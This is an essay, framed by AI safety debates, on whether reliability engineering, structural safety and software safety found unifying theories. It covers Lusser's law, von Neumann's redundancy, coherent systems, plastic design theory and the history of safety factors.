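# Did safety engineering find unifying theories or remain a collection of methods?

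## What would count as a unifying theory of safety

Safety engineering aims to prevent accidents and limit the harm from those that still happen. Its rigorous methods mostly date from after the Second World War, when the US Atomic Energy Commission was publicly debating the safety of nuclear power, as ASK Magazine's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) recounts. Before that, designers relied largely on trial and error. In aviation this was called fly-fix-fly, because engineers flew an aircraft, fixed whatever broke and flew it again. According to *The History of System Safety*, in System Safety for the 21st Century, nuclear weapons and space travel exposed the limits of this approach because they had to be safe the first time.

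AI safety researchers have become curious about whether fields such as bridge building became safe because somebody found a new theory or because builders accumulated practice from successive collapses. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that AI developers would "get there" by adopting the safety practices common in other engineering professions, and he later called for specifications hundreds of pages long. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) replies that those practices work only when engineers deeply understand what they are building. A bridge designer knows exactly what a bridge has to do, which is to stay up and sway no more than a set amount under a given traffic load and wind. Byrnes argues that nobody can write equivalent requirements for an AI that founds and runs companies, and that the understanding has to come first.

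The answer affects how AI safety researchers should divide their effort. If theory made the older fields safe, it makes sense for many people to search for a simple core, even if that slows work on today's techniques. If accumulated practice did, the same people would do more good by testing many separate safeguards and keeping careful records of what goes wrong. AI researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Boaz Barak, disagree on which to expect. Much of the effort may also be aimed at the wrong target. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that most AI safety research either tries to improve the model or consists of audits and paperwork that nobody has validated, while safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives around the model.

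### Theory, framework, local theory and toolkit

People on both sides of this dispute use "theory" loosely, and an example from a kitchen can help clarify what they might mean.

A *toolkit* is a collection of methods that people justify one by one, by experience or local argument, with no shared theory behind them. Most household advice is like this. For example, turning pan handles inward and never leaving a knife in the washing-up water are both sound rules, but knowing one doesn't help you find the other.

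A *framework* is a shared vocabulary or procedure that organises methods without deriving them. A hygiene inspector's form, with its headings for storage, preparation and cleaning, makes it harder to forget a rule, but nobody could work out from the headings how long to cook a chicken. A well-known framework in industry is the risk matrix, a grid on which engineers place each risk by its yearly probability and the severity of its outcome. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, illustrates it with invented figures. A valve that scalds a worker gets a yearly probability of 1 in 10, and an ageing tower that collapses on bystanders gets 1 in 100. The grid lets a manager compare the two risks but doesn't help anyone estimate them.

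A *local theory* explains one failure mechanism. It applies wherever that mechanism occurs but is no use outside it. For example, water is denser than oil, so water thrown on a pan fire sinks, flashes into steam and flings the burning oil across the room. Anyone who understands this can work out that water makes the fire worse and a lid will help, in any kitchen and with any cooking oil, but will learn nothing from it about food poisoning. In engineering, the theory of metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, is also a local theory.

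A *unifying theory* is a small set of principles from which people can derive a field's separate methods and predict when each will fail. Germ theory is one for food hygiene. Microbes cause much food poisoning. Heat kills them, cold slows their growth, and hands and surfaces spread them. A cook who knows this can derive thorough cooking, refrigeration, handwashing and separate chopping boards. The cook can also predict that refrigerated food will eventually go bad, because cold only slows microbes.

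Under these definitions, whether a theory is unifying depends on how broadly the field is defined. Germ theory unifies food hygiene, but it is only a local theory within kitchen safety, which also covers fires and knife injuries. A claim of unification therefore means little unless the field is specified. Some of the disagreement about engineering history probably comes from people defining the field more or less broadly. The three fields at issue here are reliability engineering, structural safety and software safety, each considered as a whole.

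### Four tests

The most demanding test of a unifying theory is whether engineers can derive the methods they already use from it. USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, a lecture slide that presents bridge building as a model for computing, lists a safety margin of three to six times the calculated load among the techniques bridge engineers have invented since the 1800s. To pass the test, a theory would have to let engineers calculate such a margin from principles and explain why one bridge needs three and another needs six, rather than just describe the old margin in new terms.

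A theory passes the prediction test if it has predicted failures that nobody had yet seen. Explaining a failure afterwards counts for little, because almost any theory can be made to fit a collapse that has already happened. A good prediction specifies a kind of failure and the conditions that will cause it. The test is hard to apply fairly, since engineers who believe a prediction will design to prevent the failure, and then no accident occurs to confirm it. Laboratory tests can partly make up for this missing evidence. Byrnes describes how teams that build high-reliability equipment subject it to vibration, vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures, and design these trials to produce large amounts of data to compare with their models. A mismatch can reveal, before anyone is hurt, something that the designers had left out.

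A theory can be true and still have no effect on practice, so the design test is whether it changes what designers do. A different drawing, material or program would be evidence that it does. A new chapter in the safety file is weak evidence, because engineers can write one after they have finished the design.

The last test is reach, meaning whether the theory works outside the field where it arose. A theory could fail this test and still completely unify its own field, so reach should count for less than derivation or prediction if we are asking only about bridges. It matters a good deal for AI, which would be borrowing the theory from another field.

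No single test is enough. The risk matrix does well on reach, since it is common across industries, and on design, since a bad enough rating can shut down a refinery. But nobody derives a relief valve from it, and it predicts no new kind of failure. The theory of burning fat passes the tests of derivation and prediction, but it lacks reach because it covers only one mechanism.

### The three fields

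Reliability engineering deals with equipment such as pumps, valves, compressors and electronic parts. These fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and MIRI's engineer writes that practitioners usually have years if not decades of historical data to work from. The counts are better for some equipment than for other equipment, because some failures are hidden. A driver notices a flat tyre on a moving car but may discover a flat spare only when it is needed. Emergency equipment tends to fail in this second way, so the failure records are likely to be thinnest for the equipment where they matter most. The field's international standards come largely from TC 56, a technical committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee has published more than 80 standards, according to IADC Lexicon's *Dependability*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary. It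 maintains the field's vocabulary and its many methods, which range from fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures) to Markov models and Petri nets. The committee's umbrella term, dependability, means the ability to perform as and when required. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, notes that some people include safety in the term and others do not.

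Structural safety deals with failures of bridges, buildings and dams, or parts of them. Collapses were once common. According to the USENIX slide, a quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed, though this figure is best treated as rough. Collapses are now rare and most large structures are one of a kind, so engineers cannot measure a bridge's failure rate by observing many copies of it. They can test beams and bolts repeatedly in a laboratory, but they have to calculate how the whole structure will behave. Committees of engineers write the design codes, such as the Eurocodes, and governments give them legal force.

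Software safety is the youngest of the three. Programs do not wear out, and a coding mistake is present in every copy from the day of release but has no effect until some combination of inputs triggers it. Faults in everyday programs are common and easy to observe, but a dangerous fault in aircraft control software may appear once in many years or never, and testing can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Rules vary by industry. Aviation authorities look to DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA, while makers of industrial control equipment mostly follow IEC 61508. *Software safety*, a University of Washington teaching slide, describes the field's aim as reducing the risk of harm "when systems containing software fail". That is too narrow, because software can also do harm while working exactly as its designers specified.

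### Reliability and safety

*Engineering a Safer World* (2012), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues for separating safety from reliability, defines a *failure* as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. This definition makes failure relative to requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

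Experts can disagree about whether a failure took place. NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December 1999, most likely because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and switched off the descent engines above the surface. Leveson counts no component failure, since the legs and software both met their written requirements. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". The two accounts are compatible because Leveson judges the software by its written requirements, while JPL's review board judged it by what its designers intended.

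*Reliability* is the probability that an item performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm. These are different properties, as an accident at Warsaw airport shows.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 carrying 70 people landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Its right wheels touched the runway about nine seconds before its left wheels. During those nine seconds the pilots could not use reverse thrust or the ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto its wheels. The aircraft's control logic released reverse thrust only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. It released the spoilers on the same condition, or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Such locks exist because reverse thrust in flight can bring an aircraft down, but the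 crew could not override them. By the time both sets of wheels were down, 1,275 metres of the 2,800-metre runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the aircraft was serviceable, although three of its main tyres had worn treads. The locks worked as designed and would have held the spoilers back for just as long with more reliable sensors. The logic was only one of the causes. The crew had come in about 20 knots faster than normal, following the manual's advice for wind shear (a sudden change of wind along the flight path), and they did not act on a cockpit display that showed a tailwind above the aircraft's limit.

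In the Warsaw accident, safety engineers would look for the *hazard*, a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. At Warsaw, this was an aircraft moving fast along a runway with its main braking devices locked out. The wet surface, the tailwind and the embankment turned that state into an accident; on a longer, dry runway the passengers might have noticed nothing. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's work to AI, points out the practical advantage of this approach. Designers seldom control the weather or the embankment, but they have some control over which states their system can enter.

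A system can also be unreliable but quite safe, like a lift that stops at the slightest fault. Making a system more reliable can even make it less safe. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

### Redundancy and independence

*Redundancy* means having more components than a task needs, so that the task still gets done when one fails. A spare tyre is a familiar example. It is only one way to make something safer, and *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on theories of accidents, describes removing the hazard as more effective. For example, a plant can switch to a harmless chemical or fit connectors that physically cannot join the wrong wires.

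How much redundancy buys depends on *statistical independence*. Two events are independent when the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and in that case the probability of both is the product of the two:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose a tank has two relief valves, either of which is enough to protect it, and each fails to open on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both valves will fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. But if half of each valve's failures come from a shared cause that jams both at once, such as a bad batch of grease, both will fail together on about 1 demand in 200. That is about fifty times as often, even though each valve is individually as reliable as before.

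## The case that probability unified reliability engineering

Of the three fields, reliability engineering probably has the strongest claim to a unifying theory. Its mathematicians reduced the study of many kinds of equipment to one problem, how the failures of parts combine into the failure of a whole, and proved general theorems about it. Engineers measured reliability before they had this theory. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) reports that soon after the First World War they compared aircraft with one, two and four engines by counting accidents per hour of flight. Engineers could use such counts to rank existing aircraft but not to predict how reliable a new one would be. For that, they needed a way to calculate a machine's reliability from the reliability of its parts.

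### Lusser's law

The usual story of how reliability engineers got a unifying theory concerns the V-1, the German flying bomb of the Second World War. Høyland and Rausand write that the first ten all exploded on the launch pad or fell short into the English Channel, although their makers had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser then worked out how a missile made of good parts could still be unreliable. Some details are doubtful, such as the attribution of the V-1 to Wernher von Braun, whose team built the V-2 rocket, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them.

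Lusser's law applies to a *series system*, one that works only if every part works. If the parts fail independently, the reliability of the system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

A missile with 100 parts, each 0.99 reliable, therefore has a reliability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. It fails almost two times in three, even though each part would seem excellent if inspected alone. If every part improves to 0.999, the missile's reliability rises to about 0.90. For the missile to reach 0.99, each part would have to fail only about once in 10,000 missions.

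The formula leads to two familiar pieces of design advice, to use better parts and to use fewer of them. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, a paper from IBM's research journal, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) call these the "two cardinal principles of reliable design". The advice has limits, however. By their calculation, a computer that had to run for about a hundred hours with a reliability of 0.95 would need parts that lasted twenty times as long as those of the day.

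### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that he published in 1956, showed that a designer can escape this limit by adding parts in the right arrangement. Suppose three machines work out the same yes-or-no answer, and a voter passes on whichever answer at least two of them give. Each machine is wrong with probability p, they err independently, and the voter is perfect. The result is wrong if exactly two machines are wrong, which can happen in three ways with a total probability of 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are wrong, which has probability p³. Adding these gives:

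P(wrong) = 3p² − 2p³

If each machine is wrong 1 time in 100, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. The benefit shrinks as the machines become less reliable. If each is wrong half the time, voting changes nothing, and beyond that it makes a wrong answer more likely.

The formula holds only if the machines' errors are independent, a condition von Neumann stated explicitly. Without it, he could guarantee only that the error would be no more than the sum of the three separate errors. Here that limit is 3 in 100, which is higher than the error of any one machine.

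A perfect voter is also unrealistic, because voters are themselves built from unreliable parts. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compares this difficulty to asking who will watch the watchman. The designer needs several voters, and then more voters to combine their votes. Von Neumann worked out what happens over many such stages. If each voter errs with a probability below 1/6, the output's error rate settles slightly above the voter's own. If voters are worse than that, the output gradually becomes as uninformative as a coin toss. To guarantee a reliable version of any network, he needed voters that erred less than 0.73% of the time. His construction also roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra step in the longest chain of operations, and he called it impractical.

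His second method, *multiplexing*, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if nearly all of its wires are active and as "no" if nearly none are. After each operation, majority votes among groups of three wires reduce the errors in the bundle. These votes work only if the errors on the wires are independent, but several wires may carry copies of the same earlier result. Von Neumann therefore had to build independence into the machine by adding a stage that shuffles the wires before the next vote. In an example from Shannon, components that err 1 time in 200 can produce an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but the machine needs 60,000 times as many components as it would without multiplexing.

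Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, proved a similar result for relays, which are electrically operated switches. Enough relays, properly connected, can form a circuit as reliable as anyone wants, however unreliable the individual relays are. A relay can fail to close when it should, or close when it should stay open. Adding a second relay in series makes wrong closing less likely but failure to close more likely, and adding it in parallel does the reverse. Four relays can reduce both errors if they are wired as two series pairs connected in parallel. If each relay makes each error 1 time in 100, the group fails to close about 4 times in 10,000 and closes wrongly about 2 times in 10,000. Unlike von Neumann's network, this one has no separate voter whose errors limit its reliability.

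Lyons and Vanderkulk turned these ideas into rules for computer designers. In their example, a computer with a constant failure rate has to run for a period equal to its average time to failure, so its reliability is about 0.37. Building three whole computers and taking a majority vote lowers this to about 0.31, because each is more likely than not to have failed by the end. But splitting the computer into 60 modules, tripling each one and putting perfect voters between them raises the reliability to 0.95.

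Finer division helps only up to a point, because every module needs voters. If each voter is 0.999 reliable, the best design has about 1,000 modules and reaches a reliability of 0.988, at about six times the size of the original computer. A design with 67 modules reaches 0.95 at 3.2 times the size. IBM later used voting among tripled modules in the guidance computer of the Saturn V moon rocket.

### Coherent structures

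By 1960 engineers had separate formulas for series systems, majority votes and relay circuits. In 1961 Z. W. Birnbaum, James Esary and Sam Saunders published a general account that covers all of them, and Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan developed it in a 1965 textbook. The reliability theorist Igor Ushakov (2006) credited that book and a Soviet one of the same year with laying the foundation of modern reliability theory. *Coherent System Structures*, a recent textbook chapter, still calls the idea the main concept of the field.

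In this account, each part has a number xᵢ, which is 1 if the part works and 0 if it has failed. The *structure function*, φ(x₁, …, xₙ), is 1 if the system works with its parts in those states and 0 if it does not. A system is *coherent* if it meets two conditions. Its structure function must be monotone, meaning that repairing a failed part never makes a working system fail. Every part must also be relevant, meaning that for at least one combination of the other parts' states, the system works if that part works and fails if it does not.

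Suppose a cooling system has one power supply and two pumps, either of which can cool the tank alone. Engineers might describe it with a *block diagram* showing which parts have to work together, with a fault tree, or as a network of links that can break. Let xᵢ be 1 when part i works and 0 when it has failed, where part 1 is the supply and parts 2 and 3 are the pumps, and let yᵢ = 1 − xᵢ.

| Method | How it describes the cooling system | Formula |
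|---|---|---|
| Block diagram | The supply is in series with two pumps in parallel | φ = x₁[1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)] |
| Fault tree | Cooling stops if the supply fails, or if pump A and pump B both fail | 1 − φ = 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂y₃) |
| Network | Cooling works if a chain of working links joins the source to the tank | φ = max[min(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₃)] |

The formulas look different but give the same answer for all eight combinations of working and failed parts, and the same probability. If the supply has a reliability of 0.99, each pump has 0.9 and failures are independent, the reliability of the system is 0.99 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.98. Beichelt (1997), in *Some Current Problems of Reliability Theory*, makes the general point that a communication network whose links can fail at random is a coherent system under the usual measures of whether its users can reach one another.

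The network formula lists the *minimal path sets*, the smallest groups of parts that can keep the system working by themselves. Here they are the supply with pump A and the supply with pump B. A *minimal cut set* is a smallest group of parts whose failure stops the system, here either the supply alone or both pumps. Either list determines the structure function, as *A probabilistic model for the structure function* sets out. The lists also put the earlier results in common terms. A series system has a single minimal path set, containing every part. A majority vote among three machines has three, one for each pair, and the group of four relays has two.

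Once a mathematician has proved a theorem for coherent systems, engineers can use it for all of these. *Reliability Block Diagram*, an appendix to a reliability course, gives a theorem that duplicating the parts of any coherent system is at least as good as duplicating the whole. Suppose a camper has two sealed torches, each with a battery and a bulb that work with probability 0.9. At least one torch works with probability 0.964. If the camper can swap the parts, the probability of getting one working torch rises to 0.980, because a good battery from one torch can be combined with a good bulb from the other. The theorem assumes that the swapping itself never fails. Unreliable voters break that assumption, which limited what Lyons and Vanderkulk could gain from smaller modules.

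Esary and Proschan later extended the account to parts with different reliabilities. Their work generalised both the 1961 results and an inequality that Moore and Shannon had proved for relay circuits. This is good evidence of unification, because the two groups had started with different equipment and the same mathematics now covered both.

### Working with incomplete knowledge

Engineers need the reliability of each part to use these formulas, but they seldom know exactly how a part's risk of failure changes with age. Barlow and Proschan partly solved this problem by proving results for whole classes of parts. One theorem covers any part whose failure rate never falls as it ages. If the mean life of such a part is μ, its probability of surviving to an age t below μ is at least e^(−t/μ). An engineer who knows only that a pump wears out with age and lasts ten years on average can therefore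 conclude that it has at least a 90% chance of surviving its first year.

In 1964 the Soviet mathematician Boris Gnedenko found another such result for a pair of units, one of which keeps the system running while the other is repaired. As Ushakov explains, if repairs are quick compared with the time between failures, the time until both units are down is approximately exponentially distributed, whatever the distribution of repair times. Engineers therefore don't need to collect detailed repair statistics, which would hardly change the answer.

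Other decisions, such as the age at which to replace a working part before it fails, depend heavily on the details. Estimating the best age takes an enormous amount of field data. Ushakov said in 2000 that the sophisticated mathematics of preventive maintenance still had no real practical applications, mostly because consistent data were lacking.

Reliability can also be hard to calculate. According to Beichelt, finding the exact reliability of a general coherent system is NP-hard. In practice, the time known exact methods take can grow exponentially with the size of the system. The theory defines the exact reliability of a large power grid, but engineers may have to approximate it.

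### Doubts within the field

Some of the sharpest criticism of reliability theory has come from people who built it. In a 2000 lecture, Ushakov complained that engineers were applying it to things it didn't fit, and he recalled a Soviet standard on the reliability of sausages. He objected mainly to its use on software, arguing that software failures are not random because the same conditions always trigger the same error. He compared software to a book with many misprints in its first chapter and none in its second. Readers will think the book is terrible or perfect depending on which chapter they read, so it has no single error rate.

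Other specialists had already built a branch of reliability theory for software. Beichelt notes that its definition of reliability closely follows the one for hardware. One early model, by Jelinski and Moranda, assumes that the failure rate is proportional to the number of faults left in the program, so a program with half its faults removed should fail half as often. This treats every fault as equally likely to cause a failure, which is hard to believe of most programs. A later model by Littlewood and Verrall allows for repairs that fail or introduce new faults.

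These models can answer part of Ushakov's objection. A deterministic program can still fail at random moments if its inputs arrive at random, so some of the models Beichelt describes assign a probability to each path through the program. But the resulting figure is valid only for one pattern of use. In Ushakov's comparison, a publisher who knew which chapters people read could estimate how many misprints the average reader would meet, and would have to start again if reading habits changed.

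Engineers continued to disagree about whether this work was useful. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, posted to a system-safety mailing list, Holloway (2015) of NASA doubted that it would ever produce useful results. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, posted to the same list, Ladkin (2020) defended it as "a justifiably thriving area of software engineering".

A broader dispute began at a conference banquet in Santa Fe in 2004, when the statistician Nozer Singpurwalla asked whether reliability theory was still alive. The audience answered with an almost angry chorus of yes. In *D'où venons-nous?*, Ushakov (2006) judged Singpurwalla's doubt correct, or very nearly so, because engineers no longer much needed new theory. The subject had developed around the unreliable military electronics of the Korean War, and he thought existing methods would cover the design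 of conventional equipment for many years.

Ushakov (2017), in *Is Reliability Theory Still Alive?*, offers a less flattering explanation. He argues that the pioneers wrote for users, but that from the mid-1970s papers appeared with unrealistic models and results that had no common-sense interpretation. He quotes a leading engineer as saying that reliability theory is for people who understand nothing about reliability, while those who understand it produce reliable equipment. Ushakov himself concludes that the theory is not dead, although its best years are over.

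Coit and Zio (2018), in *The Evolution of System Reliability Optimization*, agree with part of this criticism but are more hopeful. They write that early researchers studying how best to use redundancy often chose assumptions for mathematical convenience and rarely solved realistic problems. Later researchers accepted less exact solutions to handle mixed components and parts that degrade gradually. Coit and Zio expect sensors to make models more realistic still by letting engineers update them while the equipment is running. Their account describes a field that is still advancing, largely through better data and more flexible methods, without a new general principle.

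Both sides could be right. A theory that has solved its central problem will attract less new work. The open problems Ushakov listed in 2000 are a stronger objection to the claim of unification. They include one-off systems such as spacecraft and large dams, which still lacked adequate methods and whose failure would often do the most harm.

### What engineers have to supply

Reliability theory does well on the derivation test for methods that combine probabilities. An engineer can use it to derive the calculations behind block diagrams and fault trees, the advantage of having spares for individual parts rather than whole machines, and the point at which adding voters makes a system less reliable. It also gives conditions under which some of these methods stop working, such as when machines are wrong more than half the time.

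Before any of these calculations, however, the engineer has to decide what the parts are, what counts as failure and how often each part fails. The theory supplies none of this. A fault tree can show how a blocked pipe and a broken pump combine to stop the cooling, but somebody has to think of the blocked pipe. Many practical methods don't come from the theory either. Choosing an alloy that won't corrode, or running a component well below its rated voltage, depends on chemistry and physics, and probability enters only when someone estimates how much the choice will help. On Leveson's account of the Mars Polar Lander, both the legs and the software met their requirements. Every part would therefore score 1, and a structure function built from those parts would wrongly predict a safe landing.

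A defender could reply that every theory needs inputs. Newton's mechanics unified the motions of planets and cannonballs, even though it doesn't supply the mass of a planet. This fairly answers the complaint that engineers have to measure failure rates. It is a weaker defense of assuming that failures are independent, because testing components one at a time can't reveal common-cause failures like that of the two relief valves with the same bad grease.

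The results on prediction are mixed. The theory makes some surprising and specific predictions, such as that tripling a computer will make it less reliable on a long enough mission. Its numerical predictions depend on the inputs. If a plant fails ten times as often as its engineers calculated, they will conclude that some failure rate was wrong or that they left something out, because no accident can refute the product law. Comparing forecasts with experience therefore mainly tests the inputs, whether the forecasts come from nuclear risk assessments or from MIL-HDBK-217, the US military's handbook of failure rates for electronic parts.

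The theory has changed designs, as tripled computers show. Ushakov describes another example from his own work for GlobalStar, a satellite telephone company that planned about a hundred ground stations. His computer model calculated a separate stock of spares for each station from failure rates, costs and delivery times. Managers might otherwise have used a rule such as 5% of the units in operation, with a minimum of one. The model could find the stock that kept a station available for the most time within a budget, or the cheapest stock that met a required level of availability.

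The same mathematics also applies to pumps, relays, telephone networks and power grids, and Ushakov notes that even specialised solutions for these systems rest on the common results. It is harder to apply to safety, because the assumption that working parts always help can fail in safety calculations. On the runway at Warsaw, the pilots could have used reverse thrust sooner if a broken sensor had wrongly reported the left landing gear as compressed. That failure would have made the landing safer, which cannot happen in a coherent system.

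## The case that structural safety found a common core

Reliability theory is weakest on one-off systems, which make up much of what structural engineers build. These engineers have to calculate how much load a structure can carry, then decide how far that should exceed the load they expect. During the twentieth century they found a general method for each task. They used the theory of plasticity to find loads that a structure can safely carry, and probability theory to compare safety margins. Reliability engineering has the more general mathematics, but structural safety is probably the best candidate for a field that theory made safe, because its theories deal directly with collapse and shaped the codes designers must follow.

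### Stresses that nobody could predict

In the 1920s engineers designed steel frames by elastic analysis. They assumed that all the steel in a frame was elastic, meaning that it would spring back when the load came off, and calculated the stress, or force per unit area, at each point. They then kept the highest stress well below the level at which steel *yields*, or starts to stretch permanently.

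The British Steel Structures Research Committee (1929–1936) wanted to put this method on a rational basis, and its researchers measured the stresses in real buildings. Heyman (2009), in *The establishment of plastic design in the UK*, reports that tests on steel frames going up in London in the early 1930s revealed "startling discrepancies" between measured and calculated stresses. Very small defects in manufacture or construction, which no designer could know about in advance, could greatly change the stresses. Kurrer and Huerta write in *Beitrag zur Geschichte plastischer Berechnungsmethoden im Stahlbau*, a history of plastic methods in steel construction, that these results led John Baker, who had been developing the committee's elastic method, to change the direction of his research.

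In *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings*, Heyman (2018) uses a restaurant table to explain the problem. The laws of balance give three equations, which are enough to find the forces in three legs but not in four. An engineer can get a fourth equation by assuming that all the legs touch a perfectly flat floor. If the table weighs 400 newtons (about 40 kilograms) and its weight is central, each leg then carries 100 newtons. On a real pavement, one leg may be a fraction of a millimetre off the ground. That leg and the one diagonally opposite then carry nothing, and the other two carry 200 newtons each, double the calculated force.

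The London frames stood up anyway, and experiments in central Europe had already suggested why. Kurrer and Huerta describe how the Hungarian engineer Gábor Kazinczy tested steel beams with both ends built in, and concluded in 1914 that such a beam collapses only after it has yielded in three places. In 1928 Hermann Maier-Leibnitz of Stuttgart reported that slight settling of the supports did not change the load a beam running over several supports could carry. German-speaking engineers used to credit the "cleverness" of steel when a structure performed better than they had calculated. Baker met some of these researchers at a conference in Germany in 1936, then went home and repeated Maier-Leibnitz's tests.

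### The lower-bound theorem

The *lower-bound theorem* of plasticity replaced this cleverness with mathematics. It applies to *ductile* structures, which can deform a good deal without breaking or losing strength. If engineers can find any set of internal forces that balances the load and nowhere exceeds the material's strength, the structure will not collapse under that load, even if the real forces are different.

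Suppose the table's legs are made of a soft metal and each can carry just over 100 newtons. The two legs that first take the weight will squash slightly while still pushing back with their full strength, until the other two reach the ground and share the load. The designer only needs to know that an even split would balance the weight. If the legs were glass, the first two would shatter and the table would fall.

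The same reasoning works for a steel beam 6 metres long, with both ends built firmly into walls, that carries 20 kilonewtons on every metre (about two tonnes). The load bends the beam one way in the middle and the other way at the ends. Engineers measure the bending at each point as a *bending moment*, in kilonewton-metres (kNm). For a load w per metre on a length L, balance requires only that the moment at the ends and the moment in the middle add up to a fixed total:

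M(end) + M(middle) = wL²/8 = 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kNm

Elastic analysis gives wL²/12, or 60 kNm, at the ends and 30 kNm in the middle. A designer who wants no yielding therefore needs a beam that can resist 60 kNm. Under the theorem any split between the ends and the middle will do, including an even one of wL²/16, or 45 kNm, so a beam that can resist 45 kNm is enough. Its ends will yield when the load reaches 15 kilonewtons per metre. As the load rises further, the ends turn slightly while still resisting 45 kNm, and the middle resists the increase. If a wall gives a little, the loads at which parts of the beam yield will change, but the beam will still carry 20 kilonewtons per metre as long as the wall can hold its end against 45 kNm.

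To find out whether the beam could carry more than this, engineers imagine it collapsing by folding at both ends and in the middle, so that each half tilts by a small angle θ. Each end turns through θ and the middle through 2θ, so the yielding steel absorbs 45 × 4θ, or 180θ. The middle drops by 3θ metres and the beam as a whole by 1.5θ on average, so the load does work of w × 6 × 1.5θ, or 9wθ. The two are equal when w is 20. A heavier load would bring the beam down, so its exact strength is 20 kilonewtons per metre.

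This comparison of energies also shows why the theorem holds for ductile structures generally. In a collapse, every part that yields resists with its full strength. Suppose engineers find a set of internal forces that balances the load and is everywhere below that strength. Because these forces balance the load, the work the load does in any collapse movement equals the work that would be done against them. The yielding parts would absorb more work than that, so the load can't cause the collapse.

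The theorem explains why the London buildings stood although the calculated stresses were wrong. Those stresses balanced the loads and stayed below yield, which was all that safety required. Heyman says this is also why professors can still teach elastic analysis. This is strong evidence of unification, because the new theory explains why the method it replaced worked and shows when that method would be dangerous, such as in a brittle material. In one respect, however, the theory followed practice. A British standard permitted plastic design in steel by 1948, but Heyman writes that its theoretical basis emerged from advances in the second half of the century.

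### From steel frames to cathedrals

Engineers developed plastic theory for steel and then extended it to reinforced concrete. In 1966 Heyman applied it to stone, which can't stretch at all, by treating masonry as blocks that never crush or slide and have no strength in tension. In an arch made of such blocks, the compression follows a path called the *line of thrust*. If an engineer can find any line of thrust that balances the load and lies wholly inside the masonry, the arch will stand.

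The safety of an arch therefore depends on its shape, and stronger stone would add almost nothing. In the eighteenth century Pierre Couplet worked out that a semicircular arch carrying only its own weight must be slightly thicker than a tenth of its radius. An arch with a radius of 5 metres needs a ring of stone about half a metre thick. A ring a metre thick has what Heyman calls a geometrical factor of safety of 2.

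This helps people who repair cathedrals. Nobody can calculate the actual force in a flying buttress, the sloping half-arch that props a high vault from outside, because the force depends on centuries of unrecorded settlement. But an engineer can calculate the least thrust that will keep the buttress standing, and limits on the thrust from the vault. That is enough to design temporary props for use while masons rebuild the buttress.

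The extension to stone has some gaps. *Thrust layouts in masonry gravity structures* points out that Heyman's version assumes unlimited friction between blocks, although masonry has failed by sliding, for instance at the head of a flying buttress. Engineers know about this assumption and can check for sliding, so the problem is manageable. Bagi raises a more serious problem in *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails*, giving simple examples of block structures that meet the theorem's usual conditions and collapse even though a balancing set of forces exists. Her examples show that the theorem needs to be stated more carefully for masonry, but they don't affect the results for steel frames.

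### The history of the safety factor

The lower-bound theorem assumes that the load and the strength are known. But snow may be deeper than expected and a batch of steel may be weak, so engineers make structures stronger than the calculation requires. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood for the US standards institute, describes how they used to set this margin. Until the 1960s, codes generally limited the calculated stress to a fraction of the stress at which the material would fail. A limit of 60% of the yield stress, for example, implied a *safety factor* of 5/3. Ellingwood writes that this number was a value judgement based on experience, and that nobody knew the corresponding risk of failure. The factors generally fell over the century.

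Safety factors also varied a good deal by material. In 1980 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published a study by Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell on how to base building codes on probability. They noted that American codes allowed some steel beams to work at about two-thirds of their yield stress, a factor of 1.5, but limited timber to between a fifth and a quarter of its strength in short tests, a factor of 4 to 5. These differences reflected engineers' sense of how variable each material was.

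Structures designed with the same safety factor can have very different risks of failure. Ellingwood's team compared two roofs designed for the same snow with the same allowable stresses, one made of heavy concrete beams and slabs, the other a thin folded plate. Engineers can predict the weight of concrete much better than the weight of snow. The heavy roof is less likely to fail because most of its load is its own weight.

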